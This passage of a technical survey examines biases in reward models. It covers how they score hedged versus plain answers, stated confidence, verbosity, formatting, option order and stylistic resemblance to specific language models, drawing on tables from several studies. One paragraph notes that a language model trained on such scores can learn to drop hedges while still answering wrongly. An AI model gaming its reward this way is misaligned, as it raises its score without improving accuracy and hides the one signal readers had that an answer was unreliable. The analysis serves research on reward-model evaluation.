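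If a DPO model's implicit reward favors high confidence scores, training made those scores relatively more likely. Suppose DPO raises the probability of writing "9" after an answer from 10% to 30% and lowers the probability of writing "2" from 10% to 5%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward for "9" is then higher than for "2" by $0.1 \times (\log 3 + \log 2)$, or about 0.18. Leng and colleagues saw the same shift in the scores the model itself wrote. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Tulu-2-DPO-7B gave mostly high confidence scores, while the model before DPO gave a wider spread.

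A preference for "Confidence: 9" over "Confidence: 2" could partly be a preference for the larger number. Fein and colleagues found that some reward models favour particular points on a numerical rating scale, so they switched to the words "low", "medium" and "high". Adding the same numbers under an unrelated label, such as "Item: 9", would help separate the two explanations.

### Hedged answers in the panel of five

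Fein and colleagues provide the most evidence on hedging. They placed one hedge before an answer, changing "The answer is 12" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". They scored hedged and plain versions of both correct and incorrect answers, so they could check the ranking described earlier: plain correct, hedged correct, hedged incorrect, plain incorrect.

The answers came from four datasets. GSM8K-MC contains grade-school maths problems converted to multiple choice (7,468 test questions), and MMLU covers 57 academic subjects (13,542). PlausibleQA contains factual questions, with the three most plausible wrong answers to each as the alternatives (738). The BigBench questions came from 18 varied multiple-choice tasks (5,567).

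The middle columns of the table give the skew rate for hedging on wrong answers, which is how often each model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer to the plain version. This should be well above 50% if a model ranks answers as desired. The last column gives the average drop in accuracy when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not.

| Model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Accuracy lost (points) |
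|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 27.1 |

In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the plain wrong answer usually scored higher than the hedged one, in many of them by a very large majority. On the maths problems, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version less than 1% of the time, so the mean reward difference almost certainly favours the plain version too. DeBERTa preferred the hedged version in 38.9% of BigBench cases, so the sign of its mean difference is less certain, and a few large differences could reverse it.

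The penalty often outweighed correctness. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the model scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time. On GSM8K-MC, this held for all five models. Skywork-Llama-8B, the most accurate of the five on RewardBench 2, scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one in only 26.5% of the maths questions.

DeBERTa's loss of 9.4 points may understate its penalty, because the model chooses between right and wrong answers at close to chance and so has little accuracy to lose. Its skew rates are a better guide, and they show a weaker penalty than most other models' rates do. They also point in the same direction as Zhou and colleagues' results for the same model with unfinished sentences.

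The exception is the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, which preferred the hedged wrong answer in 62.6% of cases. With 738 questions, sampling error is about 3.5 points either way, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance. The model's preference for hedging also depended on whether it ranked the plain answers correctly. When it did, it preferred the plain version of the correct answer to the hedged version 84.6% of the time, compared with 23.5% when it ranked them wrongly. This pattern is close to the desired ranking.

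Hard questions alone don't explain the exception. The wrong answers in PlausibleQA are difficult to rule out, which makes hedging more appropriate, but the other four models still penalised hedging on the same questions. The AllenAI model preferred the hedged wrong answer in only 5.6% of the maths questions. Changing the questions moved its skew rate by 57 points, more than the spread between the five models on GSM8K-MC.

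Fein and colleagues made the same split between correctly and wrongly ranked questions for every model. The preference for the plain version of the correct answer was stronger on correctly ranked questions in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on PlausibleQA, for example, it was 97.5% on correctly ranked questions and 82.3% on wrongly ranked ones. The exception was Skywork-Llama-8B on GSM8K-MC, where both figures were 100%. Most models seem to combine a heavy fixed penalty for hedging with a small adjustment in the right direction, penalizing it slightly less on questions they rank wrongly.

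Even that adjustment may be partly an artefact. A question counts as correctly ranked when the plain correct answer outscores the alternatives. If that answer's score is high by chance, it is also more likely to beat its own hedged version. This selection effect could explain why DeBERTa shows gaps of about 15 points between correctly and wrongly ranked questions on all four datasets, even though its rankings are little better than guesses.

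### Stated confidence and correctness

Fein and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's preference for stated confidence depends on how well it can judge the answer. They first recorded whether the model gave the correct answer the highest reward. They then added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" and "confidence: high" to the correct answer in turn and recorded which version scored highest. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the preferred confidence level and whether the model had picked the correct answer. This correlation compares ranks, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relation.

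| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 |

Even the best of these correlations, for Skywork-Llama-8B, is modest. Its square, a rough measure of how much of the variation the two quantities share, is about 12%.

These correlations don't show which level a reward model prefers. A model that nearly always favours "high" and one that nearly always favours "low" could both have correlations near zero, yet they would push a language model in opposite directions. A correlation of 0.35 could come from a model that chose "high" on most questions and "medium" on the rest, or from one that chose "medium" on most and "low" on the rest. An auditor would also need to know how often each model chose each level.

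The results show that a reward model can treat different kinds of confidence differently. Skywork-Llama-8B has the highest correlation of the five, so its response to stated confidence depends most on whether it can pick the right answer. It also has the second-largest accuracy loss from hedging, at 27.1 points, and on maths it almost always prefers the plain wrong answer. A developer who chose it for its calibration on confidence labels would also get one of the largest penalties for the phrase "I'm not entirely sure".

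### Assertive tone and quantified uncertainty

Tone is harder to isolate than a fixed phrase or a number. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes it in JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of 12 kinds of bias. The paper defines assertiveness bias as favouring answers stated with strong confidence over answers with hedging or uncertainty. Its example, however, compares emphatic wording with plain wording. A correct response says plainly that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and an incorrect one begins "Undoubtedly" and says the reverse. In the capital-city test, DeBERTa favoured the more confident wording in one of these two kinds of comparison and scored it lower in the other.

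The researchers built the benchmark from 500 human-labelled pairs for each kind of bias, sampled from the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. They rewrote responses to add the feature being tested, then used a strong language model to filter out pairs in which the rewrite had reversed the correct preference. The measure of bias counts only pairs that the judge had ranked correctly before the change. This separates bias from plain error, since a judge that can't compare two numbers correctly may choose the wrong answer regardless of its tone.

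JudgeBiasBench tests 11 LLM judges and 7 reward models that output scores. Both groups showed significant biases, and susceptibility varied substantially between judges. However, if the benchmark always adds an emphatic phrase to the worse answer, it can detect a preference for emphasis but not against it. A model that deducted points for "undoubtedly" would keep choosing the better answer and appear unbiased, even though it might mark down a correct answer for the same word.

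Overall scores on the benchmark also don't show whether reward models favor confidence or hedging, because they average over many kinds of bias. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, report accuracies from 57.8% to 73.9% for five reward models. The scores also depend on the set-up. RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model built on Mistral 7B, scored 63.2% in that paper and 69.0% in the tests by He and colleagues. *BiasReducer* improves on a single category of assertiveness by treating confidence and hedging as separate attributes. But it decides which attributes matter on a given dataset by the absolute size of their relation to the reward, which ignores whether that relation is positive or negative.

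The most direct evidence on tone covers only RM-Mistral-7B, and it complicates the idea that reward models dislike uncertainty. He et al. took 50 response pairs and generated candidate explanations for the model's scores. They kept an explanation only if the model had disagreed with the human preference on that pair and the behaviour passed their two-way test of adding and removing it. GPT-5.5 then grouped the remaining explanations into six potential biases.

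Two of the six concern confidence and seem to point in opposite directions. One is assertive wording, such as "should expect" instead of "can expect", and the other is quantified uncertainty. In the paper's example of quantified uncertainty, the plain answer predicts about 70% accuracy, and the altered version adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that performance will stay close to this estimate. The user mentions run-to-run variation of about 2 percentage points, but nothing in the question supports that confidence figure. The addition admits doubt but also makes the answer sound more expert.

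A broader analysis of 100 pairs produced a list of 15 general preferences for the same model, RM-Mistral-7B. According to this list, the model rewards responses that point out uncertainty, missing information or false premises before giving a definite answer, and sometimes rewards an explicit confidence statement or percentage. It also rewards direct answers without needless commentary. These preferences are compatible if the model scores informative caveats differently from phrases that merely sound unsure.

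The procedure can't establish an average effect, because it searches for explanations that fit particular pairs and keeps the ones that work. A behaviour could pass both tests on a handful of pairs and lower the reward on most others. He and colleagues also relied on language models to group and name the behaviours, and the names cover a range of edits. Their findings justify testing quantified uncertainty on a full set of counterfactual pairs, but they are much weaker evidence than the panel's results on the single hedging phrase.

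### How far the agreement extends

All three reward models that Leng and colleagues describe preferred high stated confidence scores, and all five models in the panel penalised the hedging phrase on most datasets. These results agree well, but the 20 combinations in the hedging table provide far fewer than 20 independent confirmations.

Since the three Skywork models share their training data, the panel represents only three separate pipelines: Skywork, AllenAI and OpenAssistant. If a coin toss decided the sign for each pipeline, all three would agree a quarter of the time, while five independent models would agree only about 6% of the time. The strength of the Skywork penalties makes a chance result implausible for those models, but it is weak evidence of how another developer's model will behave.

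All of the panel's hedging results also come from one phrase, and hedges vary widely in how much doubt they express. In the reliance experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on answers phrased with "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" 8% of the time, compared with 44% for "I think it's" and 64% for "I'm fairly certain it's". The panel's phrase combines "I'm not entirely sure" with "I think", so it probably falls near the doubtful end of this range. A reward model might penalise that phrase heavily but score "I'm fairly certain" like a plain statement.

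The phrase also adds seven words to a very short answer, so part of the measured penalty could come from extra words that carry no information. A neutral opener of the same length, such as "Having looked at this, I can say", would be a useful control. DeBERTa tends to reward longer answers but still penalises the hedge, which is some evidence that length is not the whole explanation.

Finally, the panel's questions all have a short correct answer. A general disclaimer adds almost nothing to "The answer is 12", and "I'm not entirely sure" gives the user little idea of how reliable the answer is. In medical or legal advice, a hedge can identify which part of an answer is doubtful and what would resolve the doubt. Most of the 100 pairs behind the broader findings on RM-Mistral-7B came from UltraFeedback, a general dataset of instructions and responses. RM-Mistral-7B appears to reward informative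 caveats, but this may be due as much to the different questions as to any difference between reward models. Scoring the same hedges with RM-Mistral-7B and the panel, on both kinds of question, would separate the two effects.

The evidence therefore supports agreement on a fairly narrow point, which is that current reward models tend to penalise a generic expression of doubt attached to a short factual answer. Only DeBERTa shows a clear effect for emphatic phrases, scoring them lower than plain wording. RM-Mistral-7B scores assertive wording higher, but that result concerns a different feature and comes from a different method.

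### When a penalty for hedging is right

The desired ranking is easy to apply when the scorer can tell which answers are correct. For uncertain cases, let $p$ be the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose a hedge reduces the value of a correct answer by $a$ and increases the value of an incorrect one by $b$. The expected change from adding the hedge is

$$-p\,a + (1-p)\,b,$$

which is negative when $p > b/(a+b)$. Above that threshold a penalty is right, and below it the hedge deserves a bonus.

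Another experiment by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gives values for $a$ and $b$. Participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on an incorrect one, and scored zero for looking it up instead. If people rely on every plain answer and look up every hedged one, a hedge loses them 1 point when the answer is right and saves them 1 point when it is wrong. The threshold is then 50%. If they lost 9 points for relying on a wrong answer, as they might for a drug dose, the threshold would be 90%. A fixed penalty for hedging suits a language model that is nearly always right on low-stakes questions, but it is harmful where errors are common or serious.

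Needless hedges do hurt people's performance. In the same experiments, 25 participants played 50 rounds with an agent that hedged on five correct answers during the first 20 rounds. They averaged 66% in those rounds and 98% once the agent hedged properly. Another 25 played with an agent that sounded sure of five wrong answers. They averaged 76% in the early rounds and only 86% afterwards. The groups are small, but the results suggest that needless hedging does more harm at first, while the harm from misplaced confidence lasts longer.

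There is also a statistical case for scoring hedged answers lower. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues asked nine language models multiple-choice questions and prompted them to express a level of certainty in most responses. Answers with emphatic phrases were correct 53% of the time, and answers with hedges were correct 32% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. If a reward model can't check an answer, a hedge is useful evidence that the answer is wrong, so scoring hedged answers lower makes the ranking more accurate.

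That argument works for ranking existing answers. It fails when a language model is trained on the score, because the model can learn to drop the hedge and still give the wrong answer. This raises the reward without improving accuracy, and the reader loses the only sign that the answer was less reliable than others.

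## Length and formatting: where reward models differ

The five models in the panel mostly penalise the same hedging phrase, but they differ in how they score longer correct answers. Fein and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, because both short and long solutions can reach the right number. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model rewarded the longer solutions. The other four penalised them, sometimes heavily enough to score a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one.

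### Lengthening a correct answer

The researchers had the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, checked the results, and sampled one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct and incorrect solutions were similar in length, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same language model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and context, after being told to make it "at least 2–3 times longer while keeping the same answer". The rewrites averaged 477 words.

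The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

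DeBERTa's 83.7% on maths seems to reflect a preference for longer solutions rather than mathematical skill. The correct solution was always the longer one in this test, and when the two solutions had similar lengths, DeBERTa did no better than chance. Including long wrong answers would have revealed this, but each question had only one wrong answer, and it was always short.

The change in accuracy is an indirect measure of a length preference. Write $C$, $V$ and $I$ for the concise correct, verbose correct and incorrect solutions. Then

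$$\text{change} = P\big(r(C) \le r(I) < r(V)\big) - P\big(r(V) \le r(I) < r(C)\big).$$

The last column of the table doesn't rank the models by the size of their length penalties, because a question counts only if lengthening changes whether the correct solution scores above the incorrect one. For the AllenAI model, the correct solution fell from above the incorrect one to below it on at least a quarter of the questions. A reward model that leaves wide gaps between right and wrong answers could deduct just as much for length and lose far less accuracy. The column is better evidence of whether a model rewards or penalizes length, though a few large reward changes could still give the mean reward difference the opposite sign.

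Reward models from the Skywork and AllenAI pipelines penalise the verbose solutions, while those from the OpenAssistant pipeline reward them. Fein and colleagues link the penalty to data curation meant to remove a preference for long answers.

### Correlations with length point the other way

On RewardBench 2, all five models tended to give longer responses higher rewards. Fein and colleagues also measured correlations within prompts, using 64 answers that a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave to each prompt. The next table shows these figures alongside the results of the edits.

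| Model | Edit on GSM8K (points) | RewardBench 2, all prompts together | AlpacaEval, within prompts | GSM8K, within questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

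(The RewardBench 2 figures are rank correlations and the other two columns are ordinary Pearson correlations, so their sizes are not strictly comparable.)

All five reward models appear to favour length on RewardBench 2, but four of them appear to penalise it on the edits. Both results can be right because they come from different comparisons.

Part of the difference comes from mixing prompts. If $L$ is length and $x$ the prompt, the covariance between length and reward splits into two parts:

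$$\mathrm{Cov}(L, r) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(L, r \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[L \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[r \mid x]\big).$$

The first part compares answers to the same prompt. The second compares different prompts, and it is positive if the prompts that draw long answers also draw high rewards, though it also includes the arbitrary offsets between prompts. Rank correlations don't split this neatly, but they mix the same two comparisons. For the AllenAI model, the correlation was 0.369 with all RewardBench 2 prompts pooled and −0.061 within AlpacaEval prompts, but the two figures also come from different responses.

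Mixing prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the three Skywork models have positive correlations within AlpacaEval prompts too. Differences in content probably explain the rest. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, treat a response as the product of its content and its length, which affect each other. A writer with more to say usually writes more, so a longer natural response usually differs in content too, and only an artificial edit can change the length alone.

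In the earlier example of confounding, a reward model deducted a point from every long answer, but long answers still averaged 1.4 points more because more of them were correct. In general, if the reward is a weighted sum of content $K$ and length $L$, the slope of reward against length in natural answers is

$$\beta_{\text{natural}} = \beta_{\text{length}} + \beta_{\text{content}} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(K, L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}.$$

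In that example, a correct answer earned 4 points, and 80% of the long answers were correct, compared with 20% of the short ones. The fraction is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the slope is −1 + 4 × 0.6 = +1.4.

The AlpacaEval column fits this account. The five models fall in the same order there as they do under the edits, from DeBERTa down to the AllenAI model, but most values are shifted above zero. We would expect this if each model has its own length effect and all of them also reward the better content of longer answers. With only five models, the match could be luck. Two unrelated rankings of five items have a 1 in 120 chance of matching completely, and neither of the other two correlation columns matches the order.

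Better evidence comes from a correction that Fein and colleagues applied to each reward model. They recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the end of each verbose and each concise correct solution. Subtracting the average state for concise solutions from the average for verbose ones gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1, that separates the two groups. The correction then removes whatever part of a response's internal state $h$ lies along that direction before the model computes the score:

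$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

The correction should weaken the correlation between reward and length if a model rewards verbosity, and make it more positive if the model penalises verbosity. On RewardBench 2, the correction cut DeBERTa's correlation from 0.611 to 0.067 but raised the AllenAI model's from 0.369 to 0.441. So the AllenAI model appears to have penalised verbosity even though its rewards rose with length on the same responses. The three Skywork correlations also rose, but only by 0.01 to 0.04, which could be chance.

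An answer's length can also vary with whether it agrees with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the language model and the prompt, answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. On such posts, a reward model that scores agreement higher would also tend to score shorter answers higher, even if length itself had no effect on its scores.

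The effect of correcting for length also depends on the type of prompt. Huang and colleagues' correction left the four newer models with negative within-prompt correlations between length and reward on AlpacaEval, but in Fein and colleagues' tests on GSM8K it left them with positive ones, from 0.074 to 0.146. This would happen if harder maths problems drew longer answers and lower rewards. Reward would then fall with length overall, and the correction would offset this by adding reward to long answers, including those that were needlessly long compared with other answers to the same question. The correction lowered the accuracy of the answers the AllenAI model picked on GSM8K from 71.5% to 67.9%.

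### Whether the longer answers are worse

The fall in accuracy on GSM8K shows a bias only if the verbose solutions are still good answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairly small model, and tripling the length of a solution gives it many chances to make a mistake. The procedure checks that the original solutions are correct, but for the rewrites it only instructs the model to keep the same answer.

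Mistakes in the rewrites could explain some of the results, since a model that judges maths better would detect more of them. Among the three Skywork models, the ones that judge concise solutions more accurately lose more accuracy on the verbose ones. The AllenAI model doesn't fit this pattern, because it was less accurate than Skywork-Qwen-8B on concise solutions but lost nearly twice as much accuracy on verbose ones.

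Removing the verbosity direction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and left its accuracy on concise ones almost unchanged, at 81.9%. Mistakes differ from one rewrite to the next, so removing a single shared direction should not make up for them. Most of the model's lost accuracy therefore probably comes from something the rewrites have in common. This could be their length or a habit of the rewriting model, such as restating the question before each step.

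For Skywork-Llama-8B, the same correction raised accuracy on verbose solutions only from 67.7% to 69.8%, which is not statistically significant. Worse content could account for much of this model's 7.5-point loss. After the correction, the four newer models still did 3 to 6 points worse on verbose solutions than on concise ones. A small share of rewrites that really were bad could also explain this gap.

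Even if every rewrite is correct, a reader may reasonably prefer 171 words on a grade-school problem to 477. A mild penalty for verbosity may therefore match what people want, and it counters the overreliance on length that Bharadwaj and colleagues describe in preference models. A penalty that ranks a wrong answer above a right one is much harder to defend, and Fein and colleagues set out to measure that error.

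Tests that look for length bias in only one direction can miss this error. Kim and colleagues define length bias as a tendency to give higher scores to longer responses. In their diagnostic rules, they count a preference for a longer response with worse content as length bias, but they call a preference for a shorter response with worse content implausible. Yet the AllenAI model made that second choice on more than four in ten of the maths questions with a verbose correct answer.

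Kim and colleagues have a cleaner way to change length. They add or remove filler, repeat or cut sentences, and paraphrase, then use a classifier to check that the meaning has stayed the same. To diagnose a pair of responses, they make several such versions and flag the pair if changing the length reverses the reward model's original ranking in more than half of the comparisons.

These edits come closer to changing length alone, but filler makes an answer worse to read. The extra explanation in Fein and colleagues' rewrites might help a struggling pupil but bore other readers. A reward model could easily penalise filler and reward explanation, so researchers testing the effect of length need to state which they added. Running both edits on the same answers would show how much of the AllenAI model's penalty comes from length and how much from the kind of text added.

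### Bold text, lists and emojis

Formatting is easier to edit than length, because a program or a person can delete the asterisks around a bold phrase without changing the words. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran the widest comparison in *From Lists to Emojis*, using answers from seven language models to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For each of six features, they took 200 answers that contained it and made a copy of each without it. They then measured how often seven preference models favoured the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win.

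| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Compare two responses* | | | | | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.25% | 84.75% | 47.75% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% | 85% |
| *Score one response at a time* | | | | | | |
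| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr-Beta (DPO) | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 72% | 58% | 21% |

If the true rate is 50%, a sample of 200 pairs will usually give a rate between 43% and 57%. Most of the figures are well above or well below that range.

The models come closest to agreeing on bold text, which six of the seven favour, most of them almost every time. The exception is Zephyr-Beta, a language model trained by direct preference optimisation, whose reward is implicit. No model clearly disfavours lists, and ArmoRM and Zephyr-Beta are neutral on them. The models disagree sharply on emojis, with FsfairX favouring the version with emojis in 15% of pairs and Skywork-Critic in 97%. They also disagree on exclamation marks and affirmative tone.

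The three models that read both responses and choose between them favoured the tested feature in 17 of their 18 tests, and the other test was close to a tie. The four that score each response separately favoured it in 10 of 24 tests, disfavoured it in 11 and were near 50% in three. Only these four are reward models in the sense used here. Seven models are too few to show that comparing responses side by side causes a preference for these features, since the models also differ in training data. But the difference matters to anyone who uses an LLM judge as the standard for what a reward model should prefer. GPT-4 Turbo favoured all six features, so a reward model with no preference about emojis would look biased against them if GPT-4 Turbo were the standard.

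OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several biases. Its preference for bold text is weaker than FsfairX's (77.5% versus 95.5%), but its preference for lists is stronger (84% versus 68.5%). The preference for an affirmative tone reversed, from 59.5% to 30.5%.

Zhang and colleagues regard any rate far from 50% as a bias because the two versions differ only in the feature. That may be fair for an emoji, but a list can make instructions easier to follow, so a reader might reasonably prefer one. The right rate for lists therefore depends on the prompt.

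Wang and colleagues found such a dependence in Skywork-Llama-8B. To check their method, they tested seven formatting features on two sets of prompts: 512 from a broad mix of instruction and preference datasets, and 64 synthetic requests for how-to guides to everyday tasks. For this check, they told the rewriting models to leave all other formatting alone. The reward model favoured only bold text on the broad mix, but it also strongly favoured lists on the how-to prompts.

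How-to guides consist of steps in order, so this preference for lists may be appropriate. Because the preference varies by prompt, a single figure for lists is an average that depends on which prompts the tester chose. The same reward model's odd preference for triple spaces also varies by topic. Wang and colleagues tested it on all their prompt topics, with 240 examples for each, and found it in most of the conversational topics but not all.

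The dependence on prompts may explain an apparent disagreement over lists. FsfairX favoured lists in 68.5% of Zhang and colleagues' pairs, while Skywork-Llama-8B showed no preference for them on Wang and colleagues' broad mix. These are different reward models, but the edits also ran in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues removed lists from answers that a language model had written with them, presumably because they suited the prompt. Wang and colleagues told the rewriter to add a list whether or not it suited the prompt. A reward model that favoured lists only where they fit would show a preference in the first test and little or none in the second, so the two reward models may have the same preference.

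The two studies agree more closely on the features least tied to the content. Bold text raises the reward in both, and neither FsfairX nor Skywork-Llama-8B favours emojis or exclamation marks.

### Formatting in unedited answers

Correlations and edits also give conflicting results on formatting, even for a single reward model. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used FsfairX, GRM (2 billion parameters) and INF (70 billion parameters) to label preference data. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five answers from the same language model, and they labeled the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. They then counted how often the preferred answer had more of a given feature, excluding pairs with equal amounts.

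| Reward model | Longer | More paragraphs | More exclamation marks | More bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 54.9% | 55.9% | 67.6% | 65.3% |
| FsfairX | 63.2% | 57.4% | 52.0% | 67.1% |
| INF | 50.8% | 55.4% | 65.0% | 66.8% |

Every figure is above 50%, so by this measure the three reward models agree on the direction for all four features. Zhang and colleagues' edited pairs show the same direction for bold text but not for exclamation marks. FsfairX chose the answer with more exclamation marks slightly more than half the time in this data, but it favoured the version with them in only 28.5% of the edited pairs.

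Shinoda and colleagues found an even larger discrepancy on the original RewardBench. When the correct choice had more exclamation marks than the alternative, FsfairX picked it 90.8% of the time. When it had fewer, accuracy dropped to 71.1%. This gap may overstate FsfairX's preference for exclamation marks, because the two groups contain different questions. GRM's accuracy also dropped, by 9 points, and INF's by 7, so the second group may simply be harder. The same comparison for bold text is of little use because the sample seems too small. The accuracy figures for the group in which the correct choice had less bold text are all either 66.67% or 100%, which suggests that it contained only about three pairs.

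Length probably accounts for some of the overlap between features, since a longer answer has more room for exclamation marks, bold phrases and paragraph breaks. Shinoda and colleagues also tried a length penalty, subtracting 0.001 points from the reward for each character. With this penalty, the share of FsfairX's preferred answers that had more exclamation marks fell from 52.0% to 48.7%, turning a slight apparent preference for exclamation marks into a slight one against them. For bold text the share fell from 67.1% to 59.3%, so some of that apparent preference also came from length. The penalty is crude, since it reversed FsfairX's overall preference for longer answers, but the results show how easily a weak correlation with one feature can come from another.

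The conflict therefore follows the same pattern for length and exclamation marks. Reward models appear to agree when they score natural answers, because they all reward the content that tends to come with these features. Editing the answers removes much of that shared influence and shows that some models reward a feature that others penalize.

### The order of options in a question

When a prompt lists possible answers, their order can affect the score. Fein and colleagues added four possible answers to each question in a sentence beginning "The answer is either". They put the correct option first or last and recorded how often the reward model gave the correct answer the highest score. The order is part of the prompt, so it is not strictly a surface feature of the response. But accuracy depends only on how responses to the same prompt rank, so the arbitrary offsets in scores between prompts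 do not affect the result.

DeBERTa was more accurate when the correct option came last, and the other four models were more accurate when it came first. The table gives the accuracy gap between the two positions in percentage points.

| Model | Position favoured overall | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Last | 37.2 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 24.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | First | 4.4 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 21.1 |
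| Skywork-Qwen-8B | First | 7.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | First | 18.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | First | 24.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

The models split the same way as they did on verbose maths answers, with DeBERTa on one side and the four newer models on the other. The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Skywork-Llama-8B had a gap of 24.3 points on maths and none on BigBench, so a test on BigBench alone would not have detected the effect.

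The models' accuracy also depended on the position of the correct answer when the options were labelled A to D. Fein and colleagues tested each model with the correct answer in each of the four positions. On the maths questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and between 7.6 and 17.2 points for the others. On MMLU, it was 15.0 for DeBERTa and at most 5.3 for the others.

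### Resemblance to a particular language model

Reward models may also respond to combinations of habits that make a text typical of one language model. Fein and colleagues measured this with ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of a text, so it can show how predictable the text is. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, they computed the average log-probability per byte under model $m$,

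$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)} \sum_t \log P_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and subtracted the median of the same quantity over the other nine models:

$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p.$$

Ordinary, fluent text is predictable for all ten models, and the subtraction removes most of this shared predictability. A positive $\Delta s_m$ means the response is more typical of model $m$ than of the others. Fein and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward over 4,800 responses that 24 language models wrote to real users' prompts.

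For each reward model, the average size of the ten correlations was about 0.1. Individual correlations were larger, about 0.2 to 0.4 in size, and some were positive and others negative. The table shows four of the ten language models.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
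| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.23 |

All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. They disagreed about text typical of Llama-2-7B, which correlated positively with DeBERTa's scores and negatively with those of the three Skywork models. The strongest correlation in the table, 0.37, corresponds to about 14% of the variation in reward rankings.

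These figures give little support to the idea that a reward model favours the style of the language model it was built from. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, built from Qwen3-0.6B, had a slightly negative correlation (−0.05) with text typical of that model. Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the style of Llama-3.1-8B, but it favoured that of Qwen2.5-7B more.

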